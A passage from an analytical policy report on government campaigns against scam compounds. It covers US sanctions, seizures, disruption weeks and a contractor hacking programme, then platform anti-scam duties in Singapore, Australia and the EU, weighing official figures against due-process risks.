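The order directs the Secretary of State to ensure that states that tolerate scams face consequences such as reduced aid, sanctions, visa restrictions, trade penalties and the expulsion of complicit diplomats. But it gives no test for when a state "tolerates" scams, which leaves the choice of targets to foreign policy. The administration's published accounts of the campaign describe sanctions on individuals and companies, but no penalty on a whole state.

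Trump cited ordinary fraud, not AI, as the reason for the order. The order never mentions AI, and the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Combats Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes*, refers to it only as an industry for which he has removed barriers.

The action plan was due on 4 July 2026. It had to name the groups behind the scam centres, propose ways to dismantle them and create a unit within the National Coordination Center, which Trump set up in 2025 through an order on immigration enforcement. The White House does not appear to have published the plan. Some of it seems to have gone ahead, since Attorney General Todd Blanche announced a "new scam centre cell" in October, according to IANS's *FBI chief Kash Patel says $17 bn seized* (2026). The government has good reason to keep the list of targets secret to avoid warning them, but it could publish its criteria for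 listing a group without that risk.

### Who approves each tool

The campaign's tools differ a good deal in how much outside approval they need.

| Tool | Who approves it | How an affected person can object |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | A grand jury, or a judge for a criminal complaint | In court, usually after arrest or surrender |
| Sanctions | Treasury officials | A petition to the Treasury, then a lawsuit |
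| Court seizure of websites or cryptocurrency | A judge, on probable cause | A claim in the forfeiture case |
| Voluntary freezes, disconnections and account removals | The company | The company's own complaints process, if it has one |
| Hacking by contractors | One Justice and one Homeland Security official | No dedicated route |

Prosecutors can easily charge someone who is abroad, because neither a grand jury nor a judge needs the suspect to be present. A trial normally requires the suspect to be there, so the charge mainly restricts the suspect's travel until another country makes an arrest.

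In early 2026, Thai police arrested two alleged managers of Shunda, a scam compound in Myanmar, on immigration charges. According to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*, Huang Xingshan physically punished trafficked workers, and Jiang Wen Jie led a team that targeted Americans. One of Jiang's workers took more than $3 million from a single victim. The two men had moved to a compound in Cambodia after an armed group, the Karen National Liberation Army, captured Shunda in November 2025. A Thai court could examine an American request for them under the two countries' extradition treaty, but deportation would skip that step.

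The same April 2026 announcement covered the seizure of 503 fake investment websites. All had .com addresses. An American company, Verisign, runs the central register of those addresses, so an American judge can order a .com site redirected wherever its owner lives. But scammers can replace a seized address for a few dollars. After the Strike Force seized a site used by the Tai Chang scam centres in Myanmar, the operators launched a replacement, which the Strike Force then seized too.

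By April the Strike Force and its partners had restrained about $702 million in cryptocurrency, partly through court orders and partly through voluntary freezes by cryptocurrency companies. Restraint only stops the owner from moving the money, and the government must still win a forfeiture case to keep it.

In April the Treasury also sanctioned Kok An, a Cambodian senator, and the businessman Rithy Raksmei, along with associates and their companies. Americans may not deal with anyone under these sanctions, and any property a sanctioned person has under US jurisdiction is frozen. Most foreign banks also refuse sanctioned people as customers, because the banks cannot risk losing access to dollars.

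Satellite internet became a target after gangs in Myanmar replaced Thai connections with Starlink. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in October 2025, according to ScamWatchHQ. Fox News reported in *FBI seizes record-setting $8 billion in cryptocurrency amid intercontinental scam compound crackdown* that the FBI later gave the company location data and that Starlink suspended more than 7,000 terminals in Myanmar. SpaceX can suspend terminals under its terms of service, without a warrant.

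Cutting off Starlink terminals by location is fairly crude. Clinics, aid groups, journalists and others also rely on Starlink in parts of Myanmar where the military has shut down the internet, and a dish near a compound may belong to any of them. Neither the FBI nor SpaceX seems to have published how many suspended terminals belonged to people uninvolved in scams. Still, the compounds had dozens of dishes on a single roof, so most of the terminals probably served scammers.

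### Operation Blackout and the disruption weeks

Operation Blackout is the FBI's umbrella name for its work against scam compounds. It covers the Prince Group investigation, which predates the March order, as well as the Shunda and Tai Chang cases, raids in Dubai and the FBI's programme for warning victims.

The campaign also includes "disruption weeks", in which police and company staff work in the same room. A company that spots a scammer's phone number can pass it to another that holds the matching account or wallet, and each can cut off its own service immediately. This process is much faster than mutual legal assistance. Participants in the second event included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Starlink and the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Coinbase.

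| | First week, from 18 May 2026 | West Africa, October 2026 | Bangkok, around 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 7 in Thailand | 28 | 54 in Thailand and Taiwan |
| Accounts removed | 1.4 million | 3.7 million | 200,000 |
| Money | Not itemised | $11 million that could be frozen | $8.6 million frozen |

The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* gives the figures for the first week. *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (Starks, 2026) gives those for the second week, when 117 trafficking victims were also freed. The Bangkok figures come from FBI Director Kash Patel, quoted in *Coordinated scam center compound crackdown in Asia nets arrests, IP address disconnections* (Starks, 2026).

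Other counts differ widely. TechRadar's *Meta, Starlink and Microsoft team up with the FBI* reports 63 arrests in the first week, nine times the official number. Two weeks after the West African operation, Patel said it had produced 300 arrests and $15 million. He may have included raids in Ghana that began in September, but nobody has reconciled the numbers.

The weeks disrupt scams for a time. Silent Push, a security company that took part in the Bangkok operation, tracked 4,036 scam websites and found 46% fewer active internet addresses behind them. Michael Sweeney, its research director for preemptive defence, told Starks that the aim was a "stickier" effect than that of the usual takedowns, after which scams reappear elsewhere, and that gangs were running out of internet providers. He may be right, but the company was measuring an operation it took part in, just after it ended. A count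 several months later would be better evidence, and a fall in victims' losses would be stronger evidence than either count.

### Where other governments agreed

The arrests depended on local police. The joint operation with Chinese and Emirati police led to 276 arrests and closed at least nine scam centres, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. Thai police also took part. Prosecutors in San Diego charged six alleged managers and recruiters. Ghanaian and Nigerian agencies took part in the October operation, which Britain hosted under the memorandum it had signed with the United States in September. The memorandum also commits the two countries to run parallel investigations and share information.

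Myanmar's officials, by contrast, were not present in Bangkok, although scam centres in Myanmar were a key target, and the FBI did not answer Starks's questions about coordination with the country's government. For the Shunda case, FBI agents went to Thailand, where they examined thousands of phones and hard drives from the compound and interviewed former workers. The United States thus obtained evidence from Myanmar through an armed group and a neighbouring state. Asking the military government would probably have achieved little, since it doesn't control much of the border area and some militias there have profited from the compounds.

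The United States did not need foreign consent to seize dot-com addresses, impose sanctions or have American companies close accounts. It acted at home, and the rule against police action on foreign territory does not prohibit domestic actions that have effects abroad. Most smaller countries cannot do the same, because they do not host the companies that the rest of the world uses. The United States has declined to sign the UN Convention against Cybercrime, so its campaign relies on its own laws, existing treaties and direct arrangements with foreign police.

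### How much of the $17 billion is one seizure

In late September 2026 Patel told Fox News that Operation Blackout had seized roughly $17 billion, according to *Inside Operation Blackout* (DiMella, 2026). On 21 October he told a White House meeting that it had seized over $17 billion and added, "that means that's money we got back."

The Prince Group bitcoin accounts for about 88% of Patel's total, based on prosecutors' October 2025 valuation of about $15 billion. Trump told the same meeting that authorities had frozen nearly $1 billion in other cryptocurrency. That leaves about $1 billion, which could be further seizures or a higher valuation of the Prince Group bitcoin.

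The total has also changed with how officials value bitcoin. Earlier in 2026 the FBI claimed a record $8 billion, based on the coins' lower market price at the time. The figure rose to $17 billion mainly because officials went back to using the price at the time of the seizure. At late November's price, the same haul would be worth roughly $10 billion.

The Prince Group coins can't yet be counted as recovered money, because the dispute over them is still before the court. The United States announced that case a month before the Strike Force existed and five months before the order, so the coins are almost no evidence of how well the campaign works.

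Between January 2024 and March 2026, the FBI and Secret Service warned 8,935 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, saving them an estimated $563 million, or about $63,000 each. In October Trump said that authorities had warned over 10,000 people and prevented $1.6 billion in losses that year. At $63,000 each, 10,000 warnings would save about $630 million over the whole programme, so the larger figure must include something else or use a different method.

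The warnings may still be the campaign's best work, because they require no new power over anyone and most of the people they reach have not noticed the scam. Agents also referred 93 victims to a specialist in suicide intervention.

### Contractors who may hack

On 12 August 2026 Trump specified what "offensive actions" would involve. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows vetted American companies to break into the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf, and to secretly copy information or disrupt and destroy systems.

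An operation would go roughly as follows:

1. A company learns of a criminal group from its own clients or from a government agency, and proposes an operation.
2. The two officials who run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, consult each other and check the proposal against the programme's procedures.
3. They approve it in writing, unless it is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force under international law. They have no power to approve those operations.
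4. The company acts under government supervision. If it strays outside the approval, for instance by hitting an American's computer, it must stop and report this.

The main US anti-hacking statute exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum uses nearly the same words to bring the contractors under that exemption. The law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026), concludes that companies still may not "hack back" on their own.

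The limits on the programme mainly protect Americans. Any operation directed at an American must receive whatever judicial approval the law requires. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990) that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches does not cover a foreigner's property abroad, so judges would probably never review most operations. Scammers often rent space on servers shared with ordinary businesses, and those businesses would have nobody obvious to complain to if an operation harmed them. The memorandum does not require the host state's consent. Many governments regard hacking into computers on their territory as a violation of sovereignty, though others, including Britain, doubt that international law contains so broad a rule.

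The definition of a target is also broad, covering any foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against the United States, its people or its interests. The memorandum does not define the crime, and it requires neither a profit motive nor a minimum amount of harm. A fraud gang plainly qualifies, but so might a group of political activists that leaks hacked American documents. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, point out that the definition can also include groups with foreign state support. Officials are to assume that a group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A mistake could lead to an attack on a foreign state's own hackers, and Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about such misattribution and escalation.

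Other businesses can pay participating companies under contracts that let them pass on information about threats, so a company may have a financial interest in proposing operations. The two officials must review every proposal, but the memorandum also tells them to use standard templates and automate parts of the process. If proposals come in faster than the officials can read them, written approval could become a formality. A classified annex covers some of the rules for choosing targets, and the programme's annual reports go to the White House but need not go to Congress.

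The programme is still mostly a plan. Its operating procedures were due by 11 October. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that four days later officials were still choosing its leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of the largest companies will accept such ill-defined legal risks. The programme would then rely on smaller firms that have less to lose, which is not obviously safer.

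### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want to go further. In August 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act in the House of Representatives. Letters of marque were licences that let private ships attack and capture enemy vessels. Congress has the constitutional power to grant them but has not done so since the War of 1812. The bill would let the president license private parties to seize cybercriminals and their property outside the United States. Licence holders would have to post a bond.

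Under the bill, the president would decide who counts as a cybercriminal without a court finding. A licensed raid in Cambodia would be an abduction under Cambodian law and would breach the rule against enforcement on another state's territory. Judicial review after a raid would be weak, because the Supreme Court held in United States v. Alvarez-Machain (1992) that a defendant's abduction from Mexico did not prevent his trial in the United States.

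The case for the bill is that corrupt governments protect the compounds and victims cannot wait for them to change. But a private team that storms a compound would find hundreds of captives as well as armed guards, and it would have a financial reason to seize assets first. Congress has not passed the bill, but the Senate Armed Services Committee has advanced a more modest provision on cyber operations by contractors.

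### Evidence and appeals

None of the cases the government has publicised involves a critic or a journalist. The due process problems so far concern people whom officials or companies may have wrongly treated as scammers.

Sanctions raise the hardest questions about evidence. The Treasury needs only a reasonable basis for believing that someone meets the criteria, and it gives no notice before imposing sanctions. A person on the sanctions list can sue or ask the Treasury to remove them, but judges defer heavily to the government on national security, and the government may show the judge classified evidence that the person never sees. Foreigners with no property or presence in the United States may be unable to claim constitutional due process.

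The government argues that advance notice would let targets move their money within minutes and that disclosing intelligence could expose its sources. The first argument is convincing, especially for cryptocurrency, but it does not justify withholding the evidence after the assets are frozen. At that stage, the government could often protect the source by providing a summary or by showing the evidence only to a lawyer with security clearance.

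Lawsuits sometimes help reverse sanctions. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments and had both criminal and law-abiding users. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. The users who sued waited more than two years for relief, and Coinbase, a large company, paid for their case.

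On criminal charges and court seizures, the Justice Department says that defendants are presumed innocent and can contest the case. This is mostly fair, but a suspect who stays abroad has less protection, because a judge may bar someone who is deliberately avoiding an American prosecution from contesting the forfeiture of their property. Matthew Floyd of the FBI told Starks that agents must develop probable cause before they can legally seize funds, which is why money in the October operation was reported as funds that "could be" frozen. Voluntary freezes do not require probable cause, and the owner may have no court case to join until the government files one.

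Account removal has the fewest safeguards and affects the most people. The three disruption weeks removed about 5.3 million accounts, pages and groups, nearly all of them from Meta's Facebook and Instagram. An error rate of only 1% would mean about 53,000 wrongful removals, but the true rate is unknown. Meta said that most of the accounts it removed in West Africa targeted people in the United States and Britain. An automated system might mistake the account of a small trader in Accra with foreign customers for one of these.

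The companies act voluntarily, as the official accounts stress, whereas Singapore, Australia and the European Union impose legal duties on them. The American constitution restrains the government rather than private companies, so a user bringing a constitutional claim would have to show that officials coerced Meta into removing the account. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024) the Supreme Court threw out a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not link their own losses to that pressure. Someone whose account was removed in a batch of millions would find that link even harder to prove, and could usually only appeal to Meta.

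## Platform duties on scams in Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore, Australia and the European Union regulate platforms mainly because governments can reach the companies when they cannot reach the scammers. Someone writing scam messages in a Cambodian compound owns nothing that a Singaporean court could seize, but Meta has offices, staff and advertisers in Singapore that it wants to keep.

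In the first half of 2026, scammers first approached the victim online in 89% of the scam cases recorded in Singapore, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Meta's Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram accounted for 34.1% of cases.

### Meta's income from scam advertising

Platforms earn money when scammers buy advertisements. Meta projected in internal documents that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion in 2024, or 10% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025). According to a document from December 2024, Meta showed its users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads, according to exchange4media's *Meta’s 10% annual revenue comes from scam ads* (2025).

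The $16 billion also includes revenue from ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so the $7 billion, about 4% of revenue, is a better guide to what Meta earned from obvious fraud. The smaller figure leaves out scam ads that looked legitimate.

Meta banned suspicious advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud, according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*. When it was less certain, it charged them higher prices. The higher prices deter some scammers, but those who stay pay Meta more than an honest advertiser would.

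A high threshold protects honest businesses. If Meta's estimates are accurate, at most one ban in 20 is a mistake. If it banned everyone above 70%, up to three in ten of the additional bans could be mistakes. But Meta could have held suspicious ads until the advertisers proved who they were.

Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view and called the 10% estimate "overly inclusive", according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta made billions from scam ads, reports say; company disputes figures*. Nexa's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* quotes a spokesman as saying that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Removal counts are hard to interpret because they rise both when a company works harder and when scammers buy more ads. The fall in user reports is better evidence, though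 people may also stop reporting ads if nothing seems to happen.

### How the rules differ

Singapore and Australia each have one main set of rules for platforms, and the EU has two.

| | Singapore | Australia | EU Digital Services Act | EU payment rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a platform liable | Breaking a code or directive | Not taking reasonable steps against scams | Not assessing and reducing serious risks | Leaving fraudulent content up after a warning |
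| Largest penalty | S$1 million plus daily fines, rising to S$10 million | A$50 million per breach | 6% of worldwide annual revenue | The amount the bank refunded |
| Who receives the money | The state | The state, or victims who win damages | The EU | The bank that refunded the victim |
| Who hears the platform's appeal | The home affairs minister, for the new penalties | The courts | The EU courts | The courts |
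| Next deadline | 31 January 2027 for the new codes | 31 March 2027 for most duties | None set for a final decision on Meta | After a transition period |

### Singapore's directives

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, in force since February 2024, lets an office within the police issue directions to take down particular content or block a website. The office can also require online services to take preventive measures, through a code of practice for several services or an implementation directive to one company. Goh (2026), speaking as a home affairs minister in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, listed nine services and companies under these preventive rules, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Apple, Google and TikTok.

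The office issued its first directive to Meta on 24 September 2025 and gave the company six days to comply. Police had seen a rise in Facebook ads, accounts and pages that used the faces of senior office holders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). Meta said it already had specialised systems to detect impersonation, including facial recognition, according to TechNadu's *Singapore Orders Meta to Implement Facebook Anti-Scam Measures*.

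Impersonations of the listed office holders fell, but scammers switched to using other people's faces. A second directive, in January 2026, therefore extended the protection to other office holders, to people the police consider at high risk and, by 30 June, to "notable" Facebook users in Singapore. The office can issue each directive without a judge's approval. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, it only has to be satisfied that the measure is "necessary or expedient" to deal with a scam offence.

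The original maximum fine of S$1 million (about $775,000) was tiny for a company of Meta's size. Meta projected income of $16 billion a year from scams and banned goods, or about $44 million a day, so the fine equals less than half an hour of that income. The new S$10 million maximum equals about four hours. The comparison is a little unfair because the $16 billion is worldwide and Singapore is a small market. Daily fines after a conviction would also increase the total.

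The Parliament of Singapore passed the increase on 9 September 2026 in its *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), and it takes effect on a date the minister chooses. The police office will be able to impose the penalty without going to court, but it must first give the company at least seven days to object. The company can then appeal only to the home affairs minister, whose decision is final. This is weak review because the same ministry oversees the police, although Meta can afford good lawyers and has other ways to make its case.

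Goh justified one of the amendments by telling parliament that scammers use generative AI to produce convincing content faster and more cheaply, and that the state therefore needs software that can issue takedown and blocking directions automatically. Officials will check the cases in which its confidence is lower. The codes apply to scams whether or not they involve AI.

### Did Singapore's rules reduce scams?

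Singapore is the only one of the three with results to measure. Scam cases on the designated services fell by 36.5% between 2024 and 2025, from 31,184 to 19,787, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*. All other scam cases fell by only about 14%, from 20,317 to 17,521, which suggests the rules helped.

In the first half of 2026 the gap disappeared, with cases falling by 14.1% on designated services and 14.4% overall compared with a year earlier. Scams that began with a phone call, which no platform code covered, fell by 49.1%. Cases on Carousell, an online marketplace under a code since 2024, rose by 17.1%.

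The best evidence that the directives worked is the 35.9% fall in cases on Facebook, the platform that both directives to Meta concerned. Cases fell by 16.2% on TikTok and 10.3% on Instagram. Sun (2026), in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*, also cites a fall in scams that impersonate government officials, from 1,772 to 1,363. This fall is less informative about Facebook because these scammers mostly use phone calls and WhatsApp. The police attribute the overall improvement to several factors.

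### Australia's reasonable steps

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It sets broad principles, which sector codes turn into specific tasks. The six principles cover governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting, and three of them require a company to take "reasonable steps", according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. A platform is therefore not liable merely because a scam got through.

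The Australian government brought banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms under the Scams Prevention Framework in May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). At the same time it published draft codes for comment. On 31 August it made further rules, listed on the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), that exempt some platforms. Companies had to join an outside complaints scheme from 1 September, but most of their duties start on 31 March 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026), so any effect on losses will be visible only after that.

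Australia's framework covers social media, search engines and instant messaging, but not dating apps or online marketplaces, according to GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*. Both omissions look like mistakes. Dating apps are a natural place for romance-baiting, and judging by Carousell's numbers, marketplaces seem to deserve at least as much attention as social media.

Australia's framework gives victims more rights than Singapore's. Someone who loses money after clicking an ad, as the Sawyers did in Melbourne, could complain to the bank and the platform, then take the dispute to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which the government proposed as the single outside body for such disputes. Victims can also sue for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin.

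The Australian government has also proposed refunding victims with verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. In Singapore, 56.9% of reported cases involve less than S$2,000. If Australian losses are distributed similarly, automatic refunds would settle most cases but return only a small part of the money lost. They would also attract false claims, so how losses are verified will matter a great deal.

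### The European Union's two laws

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the serious risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the act, opened an investigation into Meta in April 2024. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk from scam ads, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*. The Commission mentioned ads in which AI-generated public figures promote bogus investments.

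Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The Commission says it found millions of deceptive ads that EU users saw billions of times, and this evidence seems hard to dismiss. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, so a maximum fine would exceed $12 billion. Meta can still respond, and the case had already taken more than two and a half years to get this far, whereas Singapore gave Meta six days. The EU's slower procedure gives Meta a proper chance to defend itself, but it also gives scammers more time to buy ads.

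The EU's second law is the Payment Services Regulation, on which the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in November 2025. It could move part of a victim's loss to a platform as follows:

1. A scammer posing as a bank employee persuades a customer to approve a payment.
2. The customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank.
3. The bank must refund the full amount, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).
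4. If somebody had told a platform about fraudulent content behind the scam and the platform left it up, the bank can recover the money from the platform, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*.

Banks must also cover losses if they lack suitable anti-fraud systems. But in a typical investment scam, nobody pretends to work for the victim's bank, so a victim whose bank had such systems may get nothing back, and the platform would owe the bank nothing. The platform's liability also depends on someone having reported the content, and scammers can replace an ad within minutes.

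A separate rule may do more good because it applies before anyone loses money and doesn't depend on a complaint. Under it, large platforms and search engines may advertise financial services to consumers in a country only for firms authorised there, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*. A parliamentary committee voted on the agreed text on 5 May 2026, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026), but no bank has yet recovered a refund from a platform under that text.

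### When an honest user loses an account

All these rules give platforms a reason to remove too much, because a platform risks a penalty for leaving up a scam ad but usually pays nothing for removing an honest trader's ad. Larger penalties strengthen this incentive.

The Digital Services Act partly corrects this. Platforms must give users reasons for a removal, handle their complaints free of charge and take part in outside dispute settlement. These rights may protect users less in practice. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

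In Singapore, the route for complaints depends on which power the police used. Someone affected by a takedown or blocking direction can ask an official to reconsider and then go to a tribunal with a judge or magistrate. Closing the debate on the bill, Goh said that the police had issued more than 70,000 website-blocking directions in 2026 and received six requests to reconsider. He took this as a sign of accuracy, and most of the sites probably were scams. But a small foreign business may not know that Singapore has blocked its site, or that it can object. An independent check of a random sample of blocked sites would be a better test of accuracy than the number of complaints.

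The 2026 bill will reduce protection for owners of bank, phone and online accounts. Police will be able to have an account disabled for up to 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more, on suspicion alone that someone will use it for a scam. Appeals go to the police commissioner or a senior officer, not a court. Abdul Muhaimin Abdul Malik, an opposition MP, warned that a frozen account can mean unpaid rent for people on low incomes. Goh replied that those affected could ask the police for a reasonable amount for daily expenses.

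Police will also share suspects' details with companies without telling the people concerned. A company can then choose to close an account, and only the company decides whether to reopen it. If it acted in good faith and with reasonable care, the customer cannot sue it over a block of up to 30 days. Companies had asked for protection because they feared lawsuits over shared data, so the bill in effect moves that risk from companies to their customers.

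Voluntary removals are even more numerous. The Singapore Police Force (2026) says sharing information with Meta led to action against nearly 3.8 million scam-linked accounts, pages and other items in 2026. The police emphasise the volume, but an error rate would be more useful to honest users.

The Act also allows takedown orders for other offences, including drug crimes and stirring up hostility between races or religions. More than nine in ten of the items that the office has had taken down were scams. Goh presented the software as a tool against scams, but the bill allows the software to issue directions under the Act more generally. A program can recognise a fake bank website fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a sarcastic post about religion is a crime.

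### Identity checks on advertisers and users

Codes that Singapore issued in August 2026 require Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to check advertisers' identities against government records by 31 January 2027. The platforms must also block financial ads from firms without a Singapore licence (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*). The Commission also wants Meta to find out more about who is behind its ads.

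Identity checks on advertisers reduce anonymity relatively little, because most advertisers are businesses that already have public records, and people can still post without paying. The checks would mainly harm activists who pay to spread criticism of a government, because police could demand their identity documents from the platform. A platform could reduce this risk by deleting the documents after the check. Singapore's codes, however, require platforms to keep specified account data for at least 90 days, according to Finance Magnates' *Singapore Orders Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to Block Unauthorized Financial Ads*.

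Identity checks on ordinary users would be far more burdensome, and scammers can get around them. Goh described a 30-year-old man who answered a Telegram post offering money for Carousell accounts. He verified his account with Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity, and handed over the login details. Scammers then used the account, and the check made the scam more convincing because buyers saw a verified seller. Parliament has made it a crime to supply such accounts for unlawful use, with up to three years in prison and, in scam cases, up to 12 strokes of the cane. The law presumes guilty knowledge if the person received anything in return.

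Singapore's new rules for messaging apps are milder. Apps must warn users about messages from unknown or suspicious accounts, for example by showing the account's country and creation date. They must also get a user's consent before an unknown contact can add that user to a group. A whistleblower who writes to a journalist from a new account might look like a scammer, but the message would still arrive and the sender would not have to give a name.

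### Matching faces

Face matching can find an impersonator without asking anyone for documents. Software turns the face in a suspicious ad into a set of numbers and compares them with numbers made from photos of the real person. If the two sets match and the ad looks like a scam, the platform can remove it. The method suits deepfakes well because a fake face has to resemble the real one to fool anyone.

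The system has to hold or create facial data for everyone it protects and examine other people's faces to rule them out. In a few months, Singapore's directive has widened from a short list of office holders to "notable" users. The ministry did not say in its announcement whether a notable user can refuse the protection. Making it optional would be easy, and most people at risk of impersonation would probably accept it.

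Parody is also at risk, because software that recognises a minister's face cannot distinguish satire from fraud. The directives cover only scam content, so a human reviewer should leave satire alone. But Meta would risk a fine for missing a scam that uses a minister's face and no penalty for removing satire.

### Scanning messages on the phone or on a server

The hardest question is whether apps should look for scams inside private messages. Software can do this in two places.

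With server scanning, the company's computers read each message as it passes through. By comparing messages from millions of users, the company can spot a scammer sending the same text to thousands of people. But it also gets a readable copy of everyone's conversations, which hackers could steal and governments could demand. Server scanning doesn't work on end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage, because only the phones at each end hold the keys. The company can still see some information, such as how new an account is and how many strangers it contacts, and this is often enough to spot bulk scammers.

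Software on the phone reads a message after the phone has decrypted it, so the message stays encrypted in transit. The effect on privacy depends on who learns the result. If the software warns only the user, nobody else learns anything, and the user can ignore the warning. If the phone sends a report to the company or the police, a third party learns what is in a private conversation even though the encryption still works. A later update could also make the software look for other content, such as banned political slogans.

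False alarms are a bigger problem for automatic reports than for warnings, because a mistaken report could get someone's account frozen, while a mistaken warning is a small annoyance. If one conversation in 10,000 is a scam, a detector that catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations would catch 90 scams in a million conversations and flag about 10,000 innocent ones. More than 99% of its alerts would be wrong. These rates are assumptions, but the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested did worse at catching scams, correctly identifying none.

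The measures Singapore has announced for messaging apps mostly rely on contact lists and account details, which seems sensible. The duty is open-ended, though, because the Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) requires companies to take "all reasonable steps". Australia's duty to detect scams also covers messaging services, and the government asked in its consultation whether the draft codes balanced regulation and privacy properly. The government should explicitly rule out a duty to read encrypted messages, since a company facing a A$50 million penalty might otherwise decide that reading them is safer. EU law forbids governments from imposing a general duty on online services to monitor what users send or store.

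### The companies' objections and the victims' case

Companies object that they have to pay for other people's crimes, and that heavy duties will hurt lawful customers. The Digital Economy Council of Australia's *DECA SPF Submission* (2026) argues that the draft rules for banks would entrench "debanking", banks' refusal to serve whole lines of lawful business. The council represents the digital asset industry, which has its own interest in easier access to banks, but its concern matches what Singaporean MPs reported about frozen accounts. The concern is a good reason to require banks to judge individual customers rather than whole industries.

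Goh described a 68-year-old man who thought he had a remote job and sent scammers about S$128,000, or 80% of his life savings. Police stopped him from sending another S$64,000 that he had borrowed, but they did not recover the first payment. Under Singapore's rules a platform's fine goes to the state, so even a record fine would not have compensated him. When MPs asked about a compensation fund, Goh replied that recovered money covers only a fraction of losses and that a fund might create moral hazard, meaning that people might take less care if they expected a refund.

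Moral hazard is a weaker argument against making platforms pay. Few people would risk their life savings in the hope of winning a long dispute with Meta, and a platform that has to pay would have more reason to check its advertisers. Consumer groups want the duties to go further. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, welcomed the finding against Meta but called the problem "systemic" and asked the EU to investigate other large platforms. In the United States, federal law usually shields platforms from liability for what others post, but three victims sued Meta in September 2026 over ads for fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

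The case for liability is strongest for paid ads. Meta reviews them, sets their price and takes the money, so it is reasonable to expect it to check who bought them. The case is much weaker for private messages, where Meta earns nothing from a particular scam and could find it only by reading everyone else's messages.

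## Apps restricted in the name of fraud in Russia, Taiwan and India

Since August 2025, Russia, Taiwan and India have restricted apps directly and given fraud as a reason. These restrictions differ from platform duties, which make companies look for scammers but leave their services running. Russia limited calls on WhatsApp and Telegram and later blocked both apps. Taiwan blocked the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu (RedNote). India ordered messaging apps to work only on a phone that contains the SIM card linked to the account. All three governments justified their restrictions by citing ordinary fraud rather than AI.

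### Russia's limits on WhatsApp and Telegram

Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator and censor, had threatened WhatsApp and Telegram for some time. In October 2024 its head, Andrey Lipov, said nobody would be able to call through them until they complied with its demands, according to Mediazona's *Russia blocks WhatsApp, Telegram calls to “fight crime”* (2025). On 13 August 2025 the agency confirmed that it was limiting calls on both. It cited information from law enforcement agencies, not a court order, and said the apps had become the main voice services for fraud, extortion and recruiting Russians for sabotage and terrorism.

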